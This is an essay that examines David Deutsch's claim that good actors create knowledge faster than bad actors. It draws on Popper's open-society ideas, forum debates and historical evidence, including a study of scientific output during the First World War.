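# Do Good Actors Create Knowledge Faster Than Bad Actors? The Claim, the Evidence and the Competition over Transformative Technology

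## The claim and where it comes from

The idea that good actors create knowledge faster than bad actors is an argument about how a civilisation might survive its own inventions. New technology makes everyone more powerful, but if people who want to cure, build and trade learn faster than people who want to conquer or destroy, technological progress may still leave the first group safer than before.

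The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, made the claim on 10 March 2011 in a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists, a group interested in using technology to extend human abilities. He said that the speed of progress helps give the good guys their edge over the bad guys because "good guys make faster progress". A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, shared the talk more widely, and its comments include some early criticism of the claim.

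### Why speed came into the talk

The sentence came in the middle of Deutsch's argument that science cannot predict anything whose course depends on ideas nobody has had yet. As an example, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker some years later, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that people in 1900 who tried to list the knowledge needed to supply the year 2000 with electricity would never have included the properties of the uranium atom. Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* reproduces a passage from Deutsch's 2011 book that contrasts this ignorance with Russian roulette. A roulette player cannot know the outcome but knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each. Nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilisation, because the knowledge that will shape them does not exist yet.

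Deutsch drew two conclusions from this. One was that forecasts are biased towards pessimism, because forecasters can see the dangers that present knowledge reveals but not the remedies that nobody has invented yet. But uranium also led to a danger that nobody in 1900 could have predicted, so unforeseen ideas can bring new threats as well as new remedies. Deutsch needs a further reason to think the remedies will outweigh the threats.

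He also argued against slowing down as a policy, comparing it to pulling the trigger less often in a game that still ends in death. In a line from the book quoted in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, he argues that plans against foreseeable disasters fail sooner or later and do nothing about unforeseeable ones, so people need fast progress and as much wealth as they can get. His clearest example is asteroids. The book puts the chance of a catastrophic impact at about one in 250,000 in any given year, and the next such object is already on its way, with only human knowledge to stop it. For most of human history a large enough asteroid would have ended our species, but Deutsch thinks that today it would mean higher taxes.

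Against a natural threat such as an asteroid, people need to find the answer before the threat arrives. Human enemies also learn, and they can use some of the same discoveries, so a society's safety from them depends on their speed as well as its own. The sentence about good guys therefore turns a claim about absolute speed (fast progress helps against disasters) into one about relative speed (fast progress helps our side more than theirs). Deutsch gave no argument for that step in the talk, but one can be built from the work of the philosopher Karl Popper and from *The Beginning of Infinity*, which came out three weeks later.

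### Guesses, criticism and the open society

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, denied that knowledge has any authoritative source. He argued that people guess at theories rather than deriving them from experience, then use criticism and experiment to eliminate the guesses that fail. Deutsch accepts almost all of this and calls the attitude behind it fallibilism. Fallibilists expect even their best explanations to contain mistakes, so they tend to keep changing them. People who believe that an authority certifies knowledge will look for ways to protect it from change.

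This process of finding and removing mistakes, in policies as well as ideas, is called error correction. If Popper is right that knowledge grows through error correction, how fast a group learns should depend heavily on how freely its members can propose new ideas and criticize old ones.

Popper applied the idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote during the Second World War. He thought it was better to ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage than to ask who should rule, as political philosophers had since Plato. An open society, in his sense, tolerates criticism and can change its rulers and policies without violence, while a closed society protects its ruling ideas and its rulers from criticism. Deutsch counts Easter Island among the closed societies. According to Times Higher Education's review of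 *The Beginning of Infinity*, he prefers an older explanation by the scientist and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski, that the islanders' society could not change, to the usual story that a magnificent civilisation failed because it wrecked its environment.

According to Deutsch, open societies have "traditions of criticism". He admits that the phrase sounds like a contradiction, since traditions keep things the same and criticism tries to change them. But he regards these traditions as the Enlightenment's main discovery and the basis of the fast progress since then.

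This partly explains what he meant by "good guys". In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, published as *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he suggested that the heart of morality may be not destroying the means of correcting errors. In the 2011 talk he went further and said that only the values of an open society permit sustained progress. On this view, the same habits make people both good and fast. But "good" then comes close to meaning "good at learning", which risks making the claim true by definition.

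### The principle of optimism

Deutsch states the other background idea in *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from chapter 9 of the book: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving it. He also assumes that the things the laws of physics forbid are not evils in themselves, so people could remove any evil if they knew enough. In the case of illness, he reasons that a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure exists to be found. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up the patient's personality.

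Deutsch describes optimism as, in the first instance, "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". On this view, when people try to improve something and fail, they fail because they did not know enough in time, not because the gods were against them or reason had reached its limit. He calls proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen "blind optimism", and he considers it a mistake. He told Naval that humans have what it takes to solve their problems, but that they may fail to create the knowledge they need and may destroy themselves. He added that this would not require malice, since unrecognised, well-meant errors could be enough.

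The principle applies equally to good and bad actors. If knowledge is all people need to achieve any physically possible goal, that is as true for someone designing a plague as for someone designing a vaccine. The principle alone therefore gives no reason to expect good actors to prevail over their enemies, so Deutsch needs the separate claim that good people learn faster.

Deutsch also says that an evil may be impossible to eliminate in a given period with the resources available, even though it can be eliminated in the long run. An attack can come within that period. He guesses that there have been several brief flowerings of criticism and progress, including those in Athens and Florence, and that all except the present Enlightenment soon ended, though he says he knows of no historian who has studied this. If he is right, then whatever ended those societies, their talent for creating knowledge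 was not enough to keep them going.

### Three claims

"Good guys make faster progress", "we will be all right" and "we should get there first" are different claims. People can easily infer each from the one before, but evidence for one may not support the next.

The speed claim is that good actors create useful knowledge faster than bad actors. As a first approximation, good actors pursue beneficial ends and bad actors pursue harmful ones. The protection claim is that a lead in knowledge is enough to keep good actors safe from bad ones. The racing claim is that good actors should therefore develop powerful technology as fast as they can, or at least first. Only the speed claim is purely about discovery. The protection claim adds assumptions about attack and defence, and the racing claim adds a judgement about what people ought to do.

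An invented example shows how the speed claim can be true while the protection claim is false. A town has locksmiths, who make ten useful discoveries a year, and burglars, who make one, so the speed claim is true. One winter the burglars discover a tool that opens every lock in town. Within a month the locksmiths design a lock that resists it, but fitting the new lock to every door takes another year, and the burglars need only three nights to rob the town, so the protection claim is false. Deutsch could fairly reply that he asked for wealth as well as knowledge, and that the town was short of wealth, which he defines as the repertoire of physical transformations that one is capable of causing. But he would then be conceding that faster discovery was not enough to protect the town.

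Now suppose the locksmiths had decided that, because they were faster, they should invent the master tool before any burglar could. They would have succeeded, perhaps years early. The outcome then depends on the copying lag, the time between one side's discovery and a rival's ability to use it. If the burglars need two years to steal or imitate the tool, the locksmiths have time to design the new lock and refit every door, and the race was worth running. But the locksmiths have brought the robbery forward by years if the burglars need only a week, even though the locksmiths are the faster inventors in both cases.

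Deutsch asserts the speed claim outright, but his version of the protection claim is weaker than the one above. In the talk, he described fast progress as one of the things that gave good people an edge, which is not a guarantee. He told Walker that he believes we are "in serious danger" from bad actors, whom he also called enemies of civilisation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a stronger version in *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022. He summed up Deutsch's view as the belief that creative, optimistic societies will invent safety technologies faster than static, totalitarian ones can invent disruptive ones. This is more demanding than the comparison in the talk because it sets one side's defences against the other side's weapons. Deutsch did not object to the wording, but he said he would never call self-destruction impossible.

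The racing claim is the furthest from anything he has said. He wants rapid progress in every field and distrusts moratoria, partly because bad actors would ignore them. But he told Patel that choosing which knowledge to discover first is a real problem in any research, and that work on making laboratories more secure might reasonably come before work on dangerous pathogens. He is therefore not committed to reaching every powerful technology as early as possible.

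### Who has taken it up

Critics have mostly challenged different parts of the argument. On LessWrong, *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* questioned the speed claim itself, suggesting that it might reflect a halo effect, the habit of assuming that good things go together. Commenters argued over whether Nazi Germany and the fall of Rome fitted the pattern.

The economist Tyler Cowen did not dispute the speed claim. When Patel put Deutsch's view to him, he answered "maybe" and said that destroying things costs far less than building them. That is an objection to the protection claim, and the example of the locksmiths' town illustrates it.

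Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, is the most sympathetic of the doubters. He took the epigraph of *Enlightenment Now* from Deutsch and credits him with giving a rational basis for expecting progress. But when Walker pressed him about the worst human actors rather than the typical ones, Pinker raised the case of someone using AI to engineer a supervirus, asked whether the people in white hats would outsmart the people in black hats, and said, "I think we don't know the answer." He did offer one reason for hope that has little to do with how fast anyone learns. He argued that more sophisticated technologies take more people to build, that companies and institutions constrain large networks of people, and that a lone teenager in a basement is unlikely to beat all of them.

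The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about the technologies for which that stops being true. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is dangerous mainly because of the power it would confer and because it would make other dangerous technologies easier to create. He considers a machine escaping human control the lesser part of the problem. He adds that much of the work on aligning AI with human aims, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, good actors could create knowledge faster than bad actors and still bring the danger closer.

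## Who counts as good or bad, and whether the claim can be tested

To test whether good guys make faster progress, we need a way to tell who they are. We could sort actors by what they want, how readily they use violence, or whether their institutions allow criticism of ideas and rulers. The choice often makes no difference. Nazi Germany, for example, was bad by all three standards. But Athens, which Deutsch counts among the early societies where criticism flourished, kept slaves and held an empire by force, so whether it supports his claim depends on the standard we use.

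### Three definitions

If "good" means having good ends, the speed claim is that people who want to help gain knowledge faster than people who want to harm. This version would be the most reassuring, because we fear harmful ends, but it is also the hardest to justify. Wanting to cure a disease does not make anyone better at chemistry. Critical Rationalism's *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes Popper's argument that science owes its objectivity to the public character of its method, and that the impartiality of individual scientists is a result of this objectivity, not its source. If impartiality matters less than the public process around the scientist, benevolence probably does too.

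People's aims are also hard to observe. Most people who do great harm say they are serving some good, and many of them believe it. A researcher who classifies people by their stated aims will therefore find very few bad actors. The alternative is to guess people's real aims from what they do.

Conduct is easier to observe, since historians can count wars started and people killed. If conduct defines good and bad, the claim is that peaceful actors learn faster than violent ones. This definition needs a rule for self-defence, because otherwise any country that resists an invasion counts as violent. It also needs a rule about whether violence abroad counts as much as violence at home.

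Defining good and bad actors by their institutions comes closest to Deutsch's own view, which ties morality to keeping the means of correcting errors. This definition also has the best explanation behind it, since criticism finds mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper expected openness to criticism to foster social progress and let the sciences flourish.

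But "good" now describes a society's openness rather than its aims, and a country with a free press and fair elections may still want to conquer its neighbours. Evidence that open societies learn faster is reassuring about people with harmful aims only if most of them belong to closed societies or closed groups, and that would need separate evidence.

### True by definition?

The claim that fit runners are faster could be false if "fit" means having a low resting pulse, but if it means being able to run fast, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it.

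The institutional definition makes the claim testable if a good society is one that allows criticism, because we can find out whether a country jails its critics without knowing anything about its science. Defining a good society as one that is good at correcting errors risks making the claim circular, since the usual evidence that a society corrects its errors is that its knowledge grows.

The risk of circularity is clearest in Deutsch's account of societies that hardly change. In *The Evolution of Culture*, an essay written in 1994 and later reworked for *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2023) calls a society static if its members do not notice it changing. They can expect its values, technology and ways of making a living to stay much the same throughout their lives. A dynamic society changes fast enough for people to notice, and he knows of only one that has lasted, the modern West.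 If "bad" means static in this sense, bad societies make slow progress by definition.

Deutsch also has a theory of what keeps a society static. He bases it on memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that spread from person to person. Where people criticise freely, the memes that last are the ones that many different people keep finding useful. Deutsch calls these rational memes, and they tend to be true. Anti-rational memes survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them, mostly by suppressing creativity in childhood. In his account, the secret police and the inquisitors only deal with the few people who dissent anyway.

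That theory could be wrong, so it is not a tautology, but Deutsch's argument for it is a problem. He asks us to imagine that somebody in an unchanging society thinks of a slightly easier way to grow food. The inventor would tell other people, and the idea would spread and lead to other improvements, transforming the society within a few generations. Since this never happens in static societies, Deutsch concludes that nobody there thinks of such ideas, and that something must be suppressing their creativity.

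This only follows if nothing else could have stopped the improvement. People may have good ideas and lose them because they have no writing and few neighbours. They may also have good reasons to distrust novelty. Kevin Jon Fernlund, quoted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, accepts Deutsch's distinction but argues that this conservatism was not irrational. Before science, nobody had a way to test whether a new idea was true or useful, and a family that lives on one harvest a year takes a serious risk by experimenting with the crop. If we treat lack of change as proof of suppression, we will count every slow society as unfree and can never discover one that was free.

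Deutsch believes that coercion, meaning making children do things against their will, is what disables their creativity. Anthropologists might find independent evidence by comparing how coercively different societies raise children, but Deutsch mentions this only in passing and says that his argument does not depend on it. *Static vs Dynamic Societies*, an episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything, also discusses whether the theory is testable and what the alternatives are.

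### The dispute over the colonisers

Commenters on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* ran into this problem in 2011 when they argued about European colonisers. A defender of Deutsch had defined bad guys by their conduct, as immoral people, "like prone to violence", and said that good guys made faster progress because their societies were more stable, peaceful and cooperative. A sceptic replied that many violent, expansionist empires had done quite well. The sceptic cited Nazi Germany, Japan in the Second World War, and the Europeans who colonised North America and Australia, but withdrew the German example after another commenter disputed the quality of Nazi technology. The sceptic said the colonisers were extremely violent, and in North America fought each other as well, but still won.

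A defender, apparently the same one, answered that Deutsch does not define the bad guys as the most expansionist groups. The defender argued that Deutsch would regard the colonisers as the good guys, or at least the "better guys", because their society was less static and more tolerant of new ideas and nonconformists. On this account, the native peoples had worse technology because their societies suppressed innovation.

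The sceptic doubted that the colonisers were tolerant. Many had left Europe because they did not conform, and groups such as the Puritans then persecuted everyone who disagreed with them. The defender conceded that Europe was intolerant, citing the outrage in the 1790s when the philosopher William Godwin published a memoir of his late wife that mentioned sex outside marriage. But the defender argued that a society that stays the same for thousands of years must be even harsher, and must crush everyone's spirit in childhood. "This doesn't follow," the sceptic wrote, because poor nutrition, a lack of free time and the absence of writing or markets could all slow innovation without anyone trying to prevent it.

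The defender then said that nutrition, free time, writing and markets come from ideas too. South America had llamas, but people did not breed more of them and sell them to distant towns to save labour. Deutsch himself makes this argument against Jared Diamond, whose book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* explains the continents' different fortunes largely by geography. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 2* (2026) repeats the argument, saying that llamas, horses and uranium affect history only after someone has an idea for how to use them.

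That may well be right, but it does not settle the dispute. People can be free to innovate and still not have thought of something. And if writing, markets and the use of farm animals all count as ideas, it is hard to think of a human advantage that would not count as one. Popper (1957) described a similar experience in *Science*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge. In 1919 he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper concluded that a case gives a theory very little support if the theory could have explained any case.

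The defender's reply is probably a fair reading of Deutsch. He tied progress to the values of an open society in the talk itself, so the defender did not invent the institutional standard to escape a counterexample. In the same talk, though, Deutsch used the conquistadors as an example of a morality that an advanced civilisation would have outgrown. The reply still redefines the defender's original claim, which was about people prone to violence. The defender switched to static societies after the sceptic named some violent people who did well.

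Popper's rules for science, listed in Critical Rationalism, forbid "surreptitious alterations of usage". He let people repair a theory in trouble, but anyone who found that a manoeuvre had rescued it had to test it again, a condition the blogger Alan Forrester (2017) quotes in *Popper vs Conventionalism*. Here the new test would be whether the colonising societies tolerated more criticism than the societies they conquered, judged by something other than their ships and guns.

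Another commenter came closer to providing this by describing the institutions separately from the science. The commenter argued that many Italian cities of the Renaissance had elected officials and rewarded merit, and that Galileo could publish in the free republic of Venice but had to recant after he moved to Tuscany. These are still only a few favourable examples, and the commenter cited Venice's ban on the Jesuits as a sign of its openness, although banning a religious order is itself a restriction. The cities also fought each other often, so they would support the claim much less well if good actors were defined by their conduct.

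The speed claim matters because it offers some hope that people who would do us harm will fall behind. If the colonisers count as the good guys, the people in their path have no reason to find the claim reassuring. Conquest is also poor evidence about who learns faster, since the outcome of a war depends on numbers and disease as well as knowledge.

### Right makes might

The LessWrong post suggested that the speed claim might be a halo effect. One commenter answered that the good guys' advantage is "surely" real, because governments are usually stronger than the mafia, armies are stronger than terrorists and the police usually beat the robbers. These examples concern strength, not how fast each side learns. A government can outgun the mafia because it taxes a whole country, even if the mafia learns faster.

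The defender gives a stronger answer by explaining why peaceful and cooperative societies might be better suited to progress. People who trust one another can share results and plan projects that take decades, and war interrupts both. The claim therefore need not rest on a halo effect, though it could still be false.

I would expect stability to be the weakest part of the explanation, since on Deutsch's own account static societies are extremely stable.

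Peace is a better candidate, but a society can be peaceful at home and violent abroad, and research may need only peace at home. That would explain the colonisers' success without implying that they were good. The sceptic proposed an opposite mechanism, in which people convinced they must beat rival tribes or religions by any means will innovate more. Peace could also be a result of knowledge, if knowledge makes societies rich and wealth makes them peaceful.

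A later forum post, *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, summed up Deutsch's kind of optimism as "Right Makes Might". That is a causal claim, and it could be true. The argument about colonisers went in the opposite direction, from the two sides' technology to which side was better. This is closer to "might makes right", and a halo effect would do the most damage here because it changes who we count as good.

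Deutsch reasoned the same way about extraterrestrials. Having argued that only the values of an open society permit sustained progress, he said in the talk that their morality would be better than ours. That follows if the premise is true, but nobody can then use the virtue of the aliens, or of the colonisers, as evidence for the premise.

### Knowing who without knowing what

Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The LessWrong post questions how he could then know that forecasts are too pessimistic. The speed claim raises a similar problem, because it is unclear how we can know who will learn faster if we do not know what they will learn.

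*Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the steps of Popper's argument for unpredictability. The growth of knowledge influences history, and we cannot predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, so we cannot predict the course of history. Popper thought the middle step was convincing in itself, because if we could "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", we would already know it today.

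Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. A professor can truthfully tell his students that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know how to answer, but this does not prove that the exam contains any such questions. The article also points out that we may know some things about the future without knowing everything important about it.

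The speed claim can survive even if Popper is right. Suppose two teams of twenty people proofread the same long book. On one team, everyone reads independently and reports whatever they find. On the other, the editor fires anyone who reports a mistake. We can reasonably guess that the first team will report more misprints, even though we cannot list the misprints in advance.

This is a conditional prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts with an unconditional prophecy. Popper himself made a conditional prediction about science. In another passage quoted by Critical Rationalism, he tried to imagine how someone could stop scientific progress, and listed closing or controlling laboratories, journals, conferences, universities, books and finally speech. Few would deny that this would work, but real closed societies usually keep their laboratories open,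 so the harder question is how much a partial loss of freedom slows discovery.

The proofreading example also has limits. Open societies have been ahead so far, but Popper warned that trends can reverse when the conditions behind them change. And while all misprints matter about equally, some discoveries matter far more than others. A society could make more discoveries than its rivals and still miss the most important one. We may therefore have good reason to expect an open society to learn more overall, but much less reason to expect it to develop any particular weapon first.

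### Cases that divide the definitions

A free state might build a terrible weapon to deter an attack. A tyranny might cure a disease. A group that sincerely wants to end hunger might expel any member who questions its methods.

Anders Sandberg describes the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in ancient China, as committed to a peaceful but authoritarian social order. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

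| Actor | By ends | By conduct | By institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free state with a terrible weapon | Good, if it only wants to deter | Depends on how it uses or threatens to use the weapon | Good |
| Tyranny that cures a disease | Good in this project, perhaps bad overall | Bad | Bad |
| Well-meaning group that suppresses dissent | Good | Good, if it does not hurt its critics | Bad |
| Mohists | Good | Good, if defensive war does not count against them | Probably bad |

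The free state's weapon raises the question of what "useful" means in the speed claim. If only beneficial discoveries count as useful knowledge, good actors again get an advantage by definition. It is better to count any knowledge that helps people achieve their aims, including harmful ones. In an example from Deutsch's essay, once people understand that a fruit is poisonous, some may find medical uses for it and others may poison their enemies.

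A cure discovered under a tyranny may be the work of decent scientists who argued freely in their own laboratory. But crediting the cure to their good conduct treats the laboratory as the actor instead of the state. Anyone who does this must also treat laboratories as the actors in free states, where a weapons laboratory may be secretive and intolerant of criticism.

Under the institutional version, the group that wants to end hunger will learn slowly, however good its intentions are. The Mohists' advances in defensive warfare support the speed claim if we define good actors by their ends, but count against it if we define them by their institutions.

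### A version that could fail

Popper wrote that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that people who want to test it must agree beforehand on what would refute it. For the speed claim, this means classifying the actors before looking at their results. A researcher might score each country as of 1900 on whether critics could publish without punishment and whether citizens could remove their rulers without violence. Ideally, the scorers would not know what each country went on to discover. They could also score ends and conduct, but should keep those scores separate so that nobody can switch definitions later.

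The researcher must also choose a measure of knowledge in advance. Patents, scientific papers, prizes and the time taken to solve a given problem are possible measures, but all have faults. Some countries grant patents more easily than others, and secret research may not appear in any public count. Prizes can reflect work done long before the award, possibly under a different government. A count should also distinguish original discoveries from copies.

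A large country can make more discoveries than a small one while making fewer per person. Suppose an open country of 10 million people makes three discoveries per million, and a closed country of 100 million makes one per million. The open country is three times as productive per person, but it makes 30 discoveries to its rival's 100. Anyone testing the claim should say which comparison they mean. Discoveries per person are a better measure of the effect of institutions, while the total may matter more in a war.

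Wealth matters too, since laboratories are expensive. One way to allow for both is to fit an equation such as this to data from many countries:

log K = a + bO + c log P + d log W + error

Here K is the amount of new knowledge a country produces over a period, and O, P and W are its openness, population and income per person at the start. The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the data. The coefficient b measures how much more knowledge open countries produce than closed countries with the same population and income per person. The speed claim predicts that b is greater than zero.

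Openness may be part of the reason some countries are rich. If so, holding wealth fixed hides some of the effect of openness. Ignoring wealth could exaggerate that effect, since money may help a country both to become open and to do research. A careful researcher would report the result both ways, and would also look at countries that became more open or more closed, because comparing a country with its own past removes some of the other differences between countries.

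A single inventive dictatorship would not refute a claim about averages. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that even in physics, one failed prediction rarely overturns a major theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of Neptune, which astronomers found where Newton's theory implied it should be. If they had not found it, they could have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids and kept the theory.

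Defenders of the speed claim can make such excuses too, provided that other people can check them. Popper accepted extra assumptions only if they made a theory more testable. Defenders could say that closed societies do well only in fields where their rulers badly need results. That meets Popper's standard because it predicts that these societies will lag in all other fields. They could not say that any closed society that did well must have been more open than it looked, unless someone can find evidence of that openness other than the discoveries themselves. The institutional version of the speed claim would be false if closed societies kept pace for decades with open ones of the same size and wealth, including in fields their rulers cared little about.

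## Why free criticism should speed up discovery

The argument for the speed claim starts from Popper's account of how knowledge grows:

1. Discovery needs error correction, because most new ideas are wrong.
2. Error correction needs freedom to criticise, because people notice other people's mistakes more easily than their own.
3. Bad actors must suppress criticism, because it threatens their aims or their power.
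4. So bad actors learn more slowly than good ones.

The conclusion follows only if good actors suppress less criticism than bad ones and the two sides have similar numbers of people and amounts of money. In premise 3, "bad" has to refer to an actor's ends or conduct. If "bad" meant having institutions that forbid criticism, the premise would be true by definition.

### Discovery needs error correction

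In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch points out that there are always many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Anyone who learns by guessing therefore needs a way to correct their guesses.

Mistakes also compound. Suppose a project takes ten steps, each of which relies on the one before, and a research group lets a mistake through at 5% of steps. The chance that all ten steps are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a group that lets mistakes through at 20% of steps, it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. On a project with only two steps, the gap is much smaller, 90% against 64%. If research works roughly like this, error correction matters more in long, original projects than in those that only add a step or two to what other people already know.

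A sceptic could say that discovery is limited more by the supply of ideas than by how well errors are corrected, and that a society with ten times as many people will have far more ideas. Deutsch accepts that population helps but says it has never been the biggest factor, and he compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. Athens shows that a small population can do remarkable things, but it was chosen as an example because it did so well. It tells us little about two modern states when one has ten times as many researchers. The claim that free criticism speeds up discovery is therefore easier to defend for discoveries per person than for total discoveries.

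### Error correction needs freedom to criticise

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists cooperate best when nobody directs them. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) contrasts them with people shelling peas, who would shell just as many in separate rooms. Scientists isolated from one another would soon run out of worthwhile problems, because each result suggests the next question to somebody else.

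Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work separately would fail, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. Giving each of them a full set would be little better than having one person work alone. The best method is to let everyone work in sight of the others, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step. If one person directed all the helpers, he argued, the group could do no more than the director could do alone.

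The puzzle is a better model of communication than of criticism, because anyone can see whether a puzzle piece fits, while scientists have to argue about whether a finding does. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that make those arguments productive. Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person making it. They should treat findings as common property, which he called "communism". They should be disinterested, and they should examine every belief sceptically, including those that other institutions hold sacred.

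Merton thought fraud was rare in science because rivals check each other's results. He found no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and his term "disinterestedness" does not imply that they are. His explanation agrees with Popper's view that objectivity comes from public criticism, and it means that a selfish or cruel person can do excellent science where other people check the work.

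Scientists often break these norms. *Merton Redux*, a spring 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that sociologists who went into laboratories from the 1970s onwards found scientists who were secretive about their findings and determined to protect their own ideas. The essay argues that we should read Merton as prescribing how to protect science from the state, not describing how scientists behave. If so, the gap between free and unfree science is probably smaller than his ideal suggests.

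Polanyi also thought that science needs authority. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe the results or bother to repeat the work. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring the results. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work, but preferred that risk to letting cranks fill the journals.

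Polanyi argued that this authority is compatible with free criticism because scientists hold it over each other, with nobody above them, and give their highest honours to people who overturn accepted views. Physicists took eleven years to accept Max Planck's quantum theory, but thirty years later they ranked him almost as high as Newton.

A more serious objection is that scientists may need only a narrow kind of freedom. Chemists have to be able to tell each other that a result is wrong, but they don't need the right to vote to do that. Merton knew that autocrats had supported science. Members of the Medici family, Louis XIV and Peter the Great all sponsored academies. He replied that such cases show only that science can exist under many kinds of government, and that we should ask how much of its potential each kind allows it to fulfil. That is the right question, but he had few detailed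 comparisons to answer it with. He called his view that democracy suits science a "provisional assumption", and economists have since tested it statistically.

Experiments can also reveal mistakes where people aren't free to criticize. If a rocket explodes, its designers know something is wrong. But somebody still has to report the failure and work out the cause, and engineers who expect punishment have a reason to hide it.

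### When scientists lost contact

The First World War provides a test of how much scientists depend on each other's work. When the war began, the Allies and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners) largely stopped exchanging research. After it ended, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from the Central countries until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) documents that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

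The three economists compared scientists who had relied on research from the enemy side with scientists who had relied on research from home. A before-and-after comparison would not have isolated the effect of losing contact, because average output fell during the war. Before the war, work from what became the enemy side, mostly Germany, received 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research, but only 6% of American biologists'. If contact matters, the biochemists' output should have fallen more.

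The main sample contains 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, with their publications in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, the economists fitted this equation:

papers per year = β₁ (E × A) + β₂ (F × A) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

E is the share of pre-war citations in a scientist's field and country that went to leading research from the enemy side. F is the share that went to leading research from foreign countries on the scientist's own side. A is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The scientist effect accounts for lasting differences in ability, and the year effect for anything that affected everyone equally in a given year. So β₁ measures how much further output fell among scientists who had relied on enemy research than among those who had relied on research from home.

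Losing access to foreign research sharply reduced scientists' output. The estimates imply that American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to American biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55% fewer than if they had relied only on leading research from home. Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. Before the war, scientists in the fields that relied on foreign research had about a one in a thousand chance each year of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. In a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in that chance was as large as the chance itself.

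Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they excluded chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allowed for war deaths. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries may also have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research. For the top 1% of research, the difference between the two groups' losses is not statistically significant. The scientists who had relied on enemy research also had not recovered their relative position by 1930, although the boycott had ended and journals were arriving almost as quickly as before. Losing contact may do lasting damage, or something else may have held their fields back.

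This is strong evidence that scientists need each other's latest results. It is much weaker evidence about political freedom, because the war changed scientists' access to foreign research, not their right to criticise it. A dictatorship that keeps its subscriptions to foreign journals can avoid much of the loss, however it treats critics at home.

### Bad actors must suppress criticism

A ruler who would lose an open debate has a reason to prevent one. Merton thought science could also alarm rulers when no particular discovery threatened them, because people who are used to asking for evidence may ask for it about anything. He described a "diffuse, frequently vague, apprehension" that scepticism endangers whoever holds power. This hostility stays scattered in a free society, but a dictatorship "organizes, centralizes, and hence intensifies" it, as Merton put it in a line quoted in Issues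 in Science and Technology.

But rulers can choose what to suppress. In *Science and the Social Order*, Merton (1938) noted that the Nazis prized chemistry because it was useful, and quoted Hitler's boast that Germany had the chemists and inventors it needed. Meanwhile the physicist Johannes Stark, who ran a national research institute, was attacking Planck and Werner Heisenberg for not breaking with Einstein's "Jewish physics". The Soviet Union stopped genetics research for twenty-five years, by Polanyi's count, but made progress in other sciences and later ran laboratories inside prisons.

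Polanyi believed that all Soviet scientific progress came from original thinkers who chose their own problems and investigated them in their own way. He may have been right, but he gave no evidence in the essay, and his explanation implies that a tyranny can contain enough freedom for science to progress.

The best reply to this objection is that rulers have to decide which subjects to leave free before anyone knows which will matter. A government that bans genetics because it seems politically dangerous cannot know what medicine or farming will lose. It may also be hard to keep some subjects free while controlling the rest. The habit of asking for evidence can spread from the laboratory to politics, and control can spread too. Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* explains that Polanyi expected state control of science to end in the collapse of freedom throughout society. Both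 processes may be slow, though, and ten years of free inquiry in one field may be enough to build a weapon.

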